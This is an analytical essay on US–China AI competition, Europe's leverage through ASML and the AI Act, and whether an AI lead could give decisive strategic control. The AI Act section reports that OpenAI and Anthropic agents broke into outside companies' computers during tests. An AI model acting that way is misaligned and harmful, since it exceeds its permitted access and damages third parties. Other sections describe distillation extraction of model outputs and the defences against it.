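China's leading designer of AI chips is Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares Huawei with Nvidia by multiplying the number of chips each will make in 2026 by the performance of its best chip. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 and half that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's chips will therefore provide roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia's. At half an H100 each, they would add at most 750,000 H100 equivalents in 2026.

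This comparison is between companies, and it makes the American advantage look larger than it is because Nvidia sells to the whole world. But Google and Amazon also design AI chips, as do several Chinese companies other than Huawei.

The main physical limit is the density of transistors, the switches that do a chip's calculations. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack them as tightly as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Packing them more tightly requires advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML makes the best ones, and export controls keep them out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own before 2030.

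Memory is the other limit, and currently the tighter one. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's production and doubts that Chinese factories can expand fast enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Manufacturing the processors used to be the bigger problem, and Huawei got around it partly with foreign supplies. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reported in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC despite the controls.

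To improve performance, Huawei can make each chip bigger, though bigger chips have more defects, and design chips for less precise arithmetic, which takes less silicon per calculation. It also plans to wire 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, although links between distant chips in such a system are slower. From 2030 it wants to stack layers of processors on top of each other, which Nvidia should be doing by 2028. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The performance ratio can grow even if the delay stays constant, and Epoch expects the difference in performance per chip to reach about 17.5 times next year.

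Other American analysts reach similar figures. The Council on Foreign Relations used assumptions it considered very aggressive, including Huawei output of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still put Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Hudson Institute puts the difference per chip at five to eight times. These estimates share much of their evidence, including the companies' published roadmaps, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants permission to sell chips to China, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, agree that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on many measures but see large bottlenecks ahead.

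### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and power is the input it can expand most easily, but it has less data-centre capacity. Caixin Global (2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) figures of 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China at the end of 2025. The IEA expects the United States to reach 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030. China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms, but the gap would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33.

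Some Chinese computing capacity stands idle. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that operators are struggling to sell capacity in data centres that a state programme moved to western provinces, where land and power are cheap. China can therefore have surplus buildings and electricity while facing a severe shortage of good chips. The industry ministry still wants 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, almost four times the September total.

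In capital the Americans are far ahead. The six largest US cloud companies will spend over $785 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about six times as much as their Chinese counterparts, according to the Caixin report. A more lopsided comparison comes from Stanford University's *AI Index*. As The Next Web (2026) reports, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion and Chinese $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23. That ratio leaves out Chinese government funds, and it is probably out of date. Global Times' *China’s computing card market projected to hit 1.44 trillion yuan by 2029* puts the financing of Chinese AI start-ups at over 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion, in the first half of 2026 alone. (The two counts may define an AI company differently.)

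The two countries are closest to even in AI researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Many Chinese-born researchers still work in American laboratories, so counting researchers by origin overstates China's strength.

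| What the comparison covers | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2025 | about 1.9 times |
| AI chips of the main US cloud companies against all Chinese compute | about 3.5 times |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2026 | about 6 times |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | about 16 times |
| Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | about 25 times |

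The American advantage grows as the measure gets closer to training frontier models, except in the last row, which compares two companies. American compute is probably more concentrated in a few laboratories, while China's is spread over many companies, and much of it runs existing services. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

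### How many months separate the models

The gap is usually expressed as how long ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model. IFP estimates about six and a half months. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that leading Chinese open models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Its estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months, according to NDTV. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models.

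All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the anonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if China keeps advancing at the pace the Americans did. Progress also comes in separate releases, so a single Chinese model can narrow the gap by months, and the next American one can widen it again.

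Release dates probably make China look closer than it is. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to publish theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down* adds two months for this, which would make the gap about nine months.

Stanford's index is much more favorable to China, with a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a trading website, gives the underlying scores as 1,503 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,500 points to both scores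 would halve it without changing any votes. The small lead is a fair sign that people with ordinary questions barely notice a difference, but research and difficult programming are much harder tests.

By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the leading Chinese model scored 47. According to the article, the lag could reach nine months. The index had changed its methods in the weeks before in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so the new scores overstate how much the gap grew.

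### A large advantage in compute and a short lag

Chinese laboratories are only half a year behind American ones, which is surprising given that they have a sixteenth of the compute. Epoch's table of models, for example, lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-5, a figure Epoch labels speculative. That is about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ listed for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 145 points on Epoch's index, against 150 for GPT-5.

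According to the ChinaTalk article, IFP estimates that 16 times the compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which leaves them about six and a half months behind.

Capability rises by roughly equal steps each time compute doubles. Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's numbers imply 3.25 months per doubling:

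```
months of lead = 3.25 × log2(compute ratio)
```

A six-and-a-half-month gain from distillation is therefore equivalent to two doublings of compute. Chinese laboratories have a sixteenth of the American compute but, by this estimate, perform as if they had a quarter.

The formula's prediction also depends on which ratio of computing power is used. With a ratio of 3.5, the rough figure for the two countries as a whole, it predicts a lead of about six months, which leaves nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio between laboratories is the better one to use, because chips that a bank uses to answer customers' questions don't train frontier models. But whether distillation has anything to explain then depends on how accurate that ratio is, and it includes rented capacity that nobody can count.

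Distillation works because copying a finished answer takes much less compute than discovering it. American companies now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares a Chinese model trained on the results to a student with a tutor. It cites an experiment in which DeepSeek used its own best model to teach a small one with 800,000 examples, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The experiment shows that a strong model can teach a weak one a great deal, but not that a company can come close to a rival's best models this way. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on such experiments because little better evidence exists.

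Distillation clearly happens on a large scale. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents, which show companies and universities using American models to write training data for Chinese ones. Anthropic claims that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, and the number of messages doesn't show how much a rival's model improved.

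The Chinese government has rejected the American charge of aggressive and malicious distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Chinese regulators were more moderate in talks with American officials in July 2026, defending distillation as a standard technique and saying they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, and the Chinese government encourages it at home to produce small, cheap models for factories. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

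Chinese companies have other ways to keep up. Brookings argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as real. DeepSeek's "multi-head latent attention", for example, cuts the memory a model needs while it runs. A laboratory that is a few months behind can also read about methods that work, skip those that failed, and buy training material at a fraction of its original price.

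The ChinaTalk article accepts most of this but doubts that efficiency closes much of the gap. American laboratories can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many efficient methods, and they can copy the Chinese ones. This argument seems right for published methods but is less convincing about the value of arriving second, which the article itself treats as separate and substantial. IFP's two numbers explain the observed lag without counting talent, published research or cheap data. If those also help China, then either distillation is worth less than six and a half months or compute alone would give the United States a lead of more than 13 months.

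Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and detect attempts at extraction, which is a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic thinks these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects distillers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. In programming, the steps a model takes remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks and the defences hold, China's lag should grow towards a year during 2027. But tighter limits on chips began at almost the same time and may also widen the lag.

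AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly out of fear of the White House and partly because copying Claude could at best narrow the gap, not put ByteDance ahead. This makes ByteDance a cleaner comparison. If it keeps pace with Chinese rivals that do distil, distillation matters less than IFP thinks.

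### How the export controls work

US export controls apply at several points in the supply chain. Companies need a licence to sell China any chip above a performance threshold set by the US Commerce Department. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* stresses that the target is AI and that chips are only the means. The controls are half of a strategy, and the other half is to build up compute in the United States and allied countries.

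Since January 2026 the department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The seller must show that American buyers will still have enough chips, the Chinese customer must have procedures to comply with the rules, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had made for China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that nobody can easily check what happens to an H200 once it is in China, and notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively.

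Companies that cannot buy a chip can smuggle it or rent it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a sign of smuggling in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Renting was legal for a long time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They probably chose to rent there rather than in the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. The US government already had the power to set conditions on foreign data centres that use American chips, but had not used it.

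That changed on 16 November 2026, when Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips and the Commerce Department tightened the rules on what overseas data centres may rent to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware, data centres in the region soon had spare capacity, and Zhipu postponed releases because it lacked chips.

Without any rented foreign capacity, IFP's forecast of China's compute at the end of 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100 equivalents to 6 million, still well above the 3.6 million China has at home now. The loss would be disproportionately serious because leading companies used the rented chips for frontier training. If Chinese laboratories lost half of their compute, their lag would grow by about three months under the formula above.

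### Whether the controls slow China or strengthen it

Paul Triolo and other critics of the controls argue that they push China to build an industry of its own. While Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to use Huawei's weaker chips or rewrite their software for them. Now they have a reason, and DeepSeek is moving its programs from CUDA, Nvidia's software, to Huawei's CANN. Huawei claimed in February 2026 that its chips outsold Nvidia's in China, and it has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters to early 2027. As more engineers learn CANN, it becomes easier for other customers to switch, and Nvidia may never win that market back.

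This argument is strong about demand but weaker about supply. Huawei already has more would-be buyers than chips. Memory and lithography limit its output, and more orders from DeepSeek won't get SMIC a better lithography machine. Controls on chips create a protected market for Huawei, but controls on machines and memory limit how much it can sell there. Beijing had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim by 2015, years before the sweeping controls, and it still protected its own industry when it was allowed to buy the H200. So the controls have probably sped up the switch to Huawei, but they did not cause the policy behind it.

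Under IFP's forecast, if US-designed chips supply 65 percent of China's compute at the end of 2027, other chips will supply about 3.1 million H100 equivalents. China would have to make nearly three times that amount itself to reach the same total without American designs. Without export controls, it would also have bought far more chips from Nvidia than it has.

The effect of the controls therefore depends largely on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives before about 2030, the controls will have reduced China's compute when it mattered. If it arrives in the 2040s, China may by then have its own lithography machines and a complete industry around them, partly because of the controls. American Action Forum also points out that smuggling weakens each rule and so prompts another. The controls now cover cloud services as well as chips, and in 2026 the administration restricted foreign access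 to Anthropic's most advanced models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capability into a homegrown part, which comes from its own chips, people and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and purchased training material. On that division the controls and the defences against distillation reduce only the second part. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, credits Chinese laboratories with talent as well as with a knack for loopholes, and no American rule can take that away.

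### Adoption, robots and factories

China's strongest position is in the use of AI. According to the official count in Global Times, 602 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of 2025, about 43 percent of the population and 142 percent more than a year before. The count does not measure how much work they do with it. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and that ChatGPT, which serves most of the world, has more than twice as many each week.

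Most Chinese companies release their best models openly and free of charge. Companies abroad, including American ones, have built products on them. Chinese models have also often had the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Free models bring in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits what they can spend on the next generation. Once a foreign company has downloaded a model, it doesn't depend on the Chinese developer, which can't switch the model off.

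Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese resources for capabilities. For example, China files about 70 percent of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web, but nobody has shown that these patents lead to better models. Electricity is also a resource rather than a capability as long as China lacks the chips to use it.

The Next Web reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI, so the number doesn't measure China's strength in AI today. But China has the factories, suppliers and engineers to build and repair robots, and a robot that sorts parts can run on a small model that a Chinese chip handles easily. If AI raises output mainly through ordinary use in factories, a six-month lag at the frontier will do China little harm.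 If a laboratory makes a model that can design better robots, its country will still have to build them, and China could now do that faster than the United States.

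## Europe's means of influence over AI

Despite the size of its economy, Europe has no company that makes a frontier model. It could still influence AI by controlling something that developers need, by setting the rules for a market they want to sell in, or by building enough AI of its own to manage without them. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to certain Anthropic models. This is a good test of Europe's influence, because with real influence it could have prevented, reversed or ignored the decision.

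### What ASML's machines do

Europe's best claim to an indispensable input is ASML's lithography machines. Light of a shorter wavelength lets them print finer details on silicon wafers, the thin discs that are cut into chips. ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193-nanometre light. Factories need its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light, to make the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's.

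Such light is very hard to produce. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through the machine at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. Air and glass both absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. The German company ZEISS makes the optics, which have more than 35,000 parts.

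ASML had a working prototype of an EUV lithography machine in 2001, but the technology produced its first commercial chips only in 2019, after billions of euros of spending, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that make older kinds of lithography machine, abandoned EUV during that time. A new rival would have to catch up with ASML's suppliers as well as ASML.

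China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters found that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

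These estimates differ partly because some are for a prototype that prints a working chip and others are for a machine that a factory can run day and night. ASML took 18 years to get from the first to the second. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and can take ASML's machines apart. If it took half as long, counting from early 2025, it would have a commercial machine in about 2034. ASML's monopoly therefore looks safe for the rest of this decade and probably somewhat longer.

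Even a complete monopoly on chipmaking machines gives only slow and indirect control over AI. ASML can keep new chip factories from opening by refusing to sell them machines, but chipmakers such as TSMC already have their machines, and AI companies already have their chips. Refusing to service machines would do harm sooner. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that Chinese factories would get fewer good chips from each wafer within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their equipment. That is a serious threat to a chipmaker, but it would not have restored a European customer's access to an Anthropic model in June.

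### Whose decision it is to withhold them

The Dutch government holds the legal power to license ASML's exports. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that its controls rest on the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and on additional national measures. Because member states issue the licences, the European Commission cannot simply order ASML to make or refuse a sale.

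The United States nevertheless plays a large part in these decisions. ASML once had a Chinese order for an EUV machine and a Dutch licence to export it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte a classified intelligence report. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

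Washington alone could not have blocked ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China. According to eeNews Europe's *US lobbied hard to deny China EUV lithography*, it could do so only if American components made up more than 25 percent of the machine, and they did not. Van Gerven likewise writes in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* that the US government formally had no means to force ASML to stop. So the Dutch made the decision, but they had been willing to license the sale before the Americans objected.

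Dutch policy has since become stricter. A national licence rule for some DUV machines took effect in September 2023. The government announced in 2024 that the rule would cover more types (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024), and in 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). The trade minister, Reinette Klever, cited security as her reason for the 2024 expansion. A Dutch government can have its own worries about what China does with the machines, so it would be wrong to treat the stricter policy as mere obedience.

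A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would leave the Dutch much less choice. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they failed, Washington could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running there. Chinese engineers use them to make Huawei's AI chips by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer good chips.

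The Dutch government calls the bill's reach unacceptable. In The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, accepts the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands but insists that cooperation must be voluntary. The Dutch also have a financial interest, since China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 and the company's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

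The ban might also work less well than its sponsors hope. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. China has also begun to make its own machines, though they are far from matching ASML's. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports plans for only about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

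The Dutch government could ask for something in return for each restriction on ASML's sales to China, so critics have a point when they complain that it gives in to Washington despite holding Europe's strongest geopolitical lever. It has much less leverage against the United States. ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013, and ASML's *Making EUV* traces the technology's early development to laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States. If the Dutch refused to supply American chipmakers, Washington could block exports of the light sources, and nobody would get a machine. Each government can stop new machines from reaching China, but neither can use ASML against the other without wrecking the company.

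### The Brussels effect

Europe can make rules for technology it doesn't own. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to the rest of the world through companies' choices. A company that wants European customers has to follow European law. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company sells the European version everywhere. Apple, for example, switched its iPhones to USB-C worldwide after the EU passed a law requiring it for phones sold in Europe.

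Bradford lists five conditions for this. The market must be large, and the regulator must be able to enforce its rules. Those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. Companies must be unable to avoid them by moving, and making a separate version of a product for Europe must be impractical.

AI meets some of these conditions. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. A frontier model is also far too expensive to train twice. Rules about training and testing should therefore affect the whole world, since a company that has tested whether a model can help make biological weapons doesn't need to repeat the test for its customers in Brazil.

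But companies can easily change much of what people see of a model from country to country. They can add a label, block a feature or adjust a filter for European users only. They can also keep a product out of Europe, at least for a while. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there. The Brussels effect depends on how much a company wants European customers, and the most important uses of advanced AI may not involve customers. A company that used its best model only to improve its next one would have nothing on the European market for Brussels to regulate.

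### What the Commission can do and has done

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also address the risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical or cyber attacks, and of a model acting outside human control.

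A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above that threshold and that Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored almost as high, is well below it. Efficient training and distillation make the threshold a poor guide to what a model can do, though the Commission can add models that fall below it.

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. If that isn't enough, the Commission can order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The 7 percent that press reports often mention applies to practices the AI Act bans.

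The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

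In October the AI Office took up a more serious matter after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside companies' computers during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission asked both developers for information about the incidents. Some lawyers think the Commission has no power here, because the Act covers models on the market and not those still in testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the dispute. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the European market.

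If the courts accept that reading, the Act would cover some unreleased models, but only after something had gone wrong. If they reject it, a developer could keep its most capable systems outside EU oversight by not selling them. Even so, both companies take the Commission seriously. They told it about the incidents before telling the public, and they have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

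None of this would have helped in June, because the Commission can take an American model off the European market but can't make an American company supply one.

### Chips, money and Mistral

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. They propose measuring it by the shares of a country's computing power and available frontier models that are its own. Europe is weak by both measures. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, the EU had about 5 percent of the world's capacity, compared with about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The data covered only a minority of clusters, but no plausible correction would raise the EU's share to match its share of world economic output.

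Britain, Sweden, France and Germany together attracted about $13 billion of private AI investment in 2024, an eighth of the American total, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025. Much of Google DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, is in London, but an American company has owned it since 2014.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for four or five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five centres filled with Nvidia B300s, each worth about three and a half H100s on Somala and Bye's figures, would add about 1.75 million H100 equivalents, nearly 40 percent of what IFP thinks China has now. That would be a great improvement, but American and Chinese capacity will keep growing while Europe builds. The chips would also be American, so the US government could restrict later deliveries.

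Europe's leading independent developer is Mistral, a French company whose largest shareholder has been ASML since September 2025. Mistral trained its December 2025 flagship, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. By Mistral's own account, the model debuted sixth among open models on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, behind several Chinese models. The gap is probably larger on harder tasks, so Mistral was well behind even the best Chinese laboratories.

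Less capable models are still useful. After the June suspension, a European company could have moved its work to Mistral, or to a Chinese open model running on its own computers. It would hardly have noticed the difference when translating contracts, but the difference could have been decisive when trying to find security holes before an attacker did. Europe's dependence varies with the task and is greatest in the few areas where only the newest models are good enough.

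### Alignment, independence or a coalition

Some people think Europe should accept this dependence and get good terms for it. In a joint statement with Washington in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Aligning with the United States gives European companies the best technology soonest, and European governments already rely on American protection. The June suspension is the best argument against this approach, because an ally that relies on American models can lose access to them through a decision it has no part in. Supporters could answer that close allies have the best chance of an exemption, but Washington would also decide who gets one.

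Others want Europe to build its own capacity. In 2025 the EuroStack initiative called for about €300 billion of investment over ten years in European chips, cloud services, AI and other digital technology. But the six largest American cloud companies are spending more than twice that sum in 2026 alone. Independence in frontier AI therefore seems out of reach on a budget near this size, but building enough capacity to keep hospitals, banks and ministries running seems achievable.

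How much that matters depends on whether only a few actors will be able to build frontier models. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey in which 46 percent of respondents expected only two or three actors to have that ability in 2035, while 54 percent expected dozens. Few were in the middle. The sample was not representative, and only 5 percent of those who gave their location were in Europe, so the result is better evidence of disagreement than of what will happen. If the 54 percent are right, Europe can reach the frontier late without serious disadvantage.

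The remaining option is a coalition of middle powers, which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged at Davos in January 2026. Its members would have more to bargain with than Europe alone. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has ZEISS, South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals that chip factories need. The United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by blocking exports of its light sources, but it could not quickly replace Korean memory.

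These countries depend on the United States for defence against different enemies. South Korea, for example, would have to risk American protection from North Korea to preserve a European bank's access to a chatbot, and Washington would not believe that it would do so. A coalition has better prospects if it asks for less. Its members could share computing capacity and jointly buy American models under contracts that require notice before access ends. They may have a little more say over rules. Respondents in Brandt and Segal's survey expected the EU to be an important driver of global governance, but more of them chose an agreement between Washington and Beijing than any other route to binding rules.

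## Whether a lead in AI would give control over other countries

Control of advanced AI can mean at least four things. The laboratory that trains a model decides what it learns and holds its weights, the file of numbers that makes it work. The owner of the chips can refuse to run the model. Whoever directs its use decides which tasks it does and for whom. A government might also use it to rule other countries, and this kind of control matters most for the world's future.

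A country or company can have one kind of control without the others. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models partly on computers that belong to Amazon and Google. In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two of those models, although it had not built them. A government that controls access to AI doesn't necessarily control other countries, and none yet rules another by means of AI.

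### The argument for a decisive advantage

The argument that a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage has five premises:

1. One country automates AI research before its rivals do.
2. Its lead then grows.
3. The lead turns into military or economic superiority before rivals can copy the technology, steal it or sabotage it.
4. Nuclear weapons do not protect the rivals.
5. The leader chooses to use its superiority.

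If each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true and the premises were independent, the whole argument would have about a 17 percent chance of being right. The actual figure would be higher, because if one premise is true, the others are more likely to be true. For example, AI that improved dramatically within weeks would help its owner design weapons and also leave rivals less time to react. If a premise is false, the leader may still gain a good deal of influence, though not control.

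### Who automates AI research first

According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), AI research becomes automatable when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. The paper collects evidence that American companies are moving in this direction. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported a gain of about four times with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and said each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of these figures are companies' or workers' own reports, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret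 but the upward trend clear.

The United States has more compute and better models, so it is the most likely to automate AI research first. But there may be no clear moment when this happens, because automation will probably spread from task to task. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Several American companies will probably be close together as automation spreads, with Chinese companies about half a year behind. A company could also keep people in the process after it stops needing them, because of regulation or habit.

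### Whether progress would feed on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same chips. Those models do more of the research, which produces better algorithms. But good ideas also get harder to find, so each round may add less than the one before. Their condition for progress that speeds up by itself, without more staff or chips, is that this product exceeds one:

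```
gain = (algorithmic progress from more research effort)
     × (research effort from more capable AI)
     × (AI capability from better algorithms)
```

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. They set the return to research effort at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The product therefore exceeds one only if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since companies began to use coding agents, which makes the product about 0.6.

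A gain of 0.6 is too small for self-sustaining acceleration, but it still amplifies progress strongly. If a company permanently increases its research effort by 1 percent, its algorithms improve by 1 percent directly, then by another 0.6 percent because the better AI helps with research, then by about 0.35 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. Feedback of this strength would magnify the American advantage in chips and money but would not make it grow forever.

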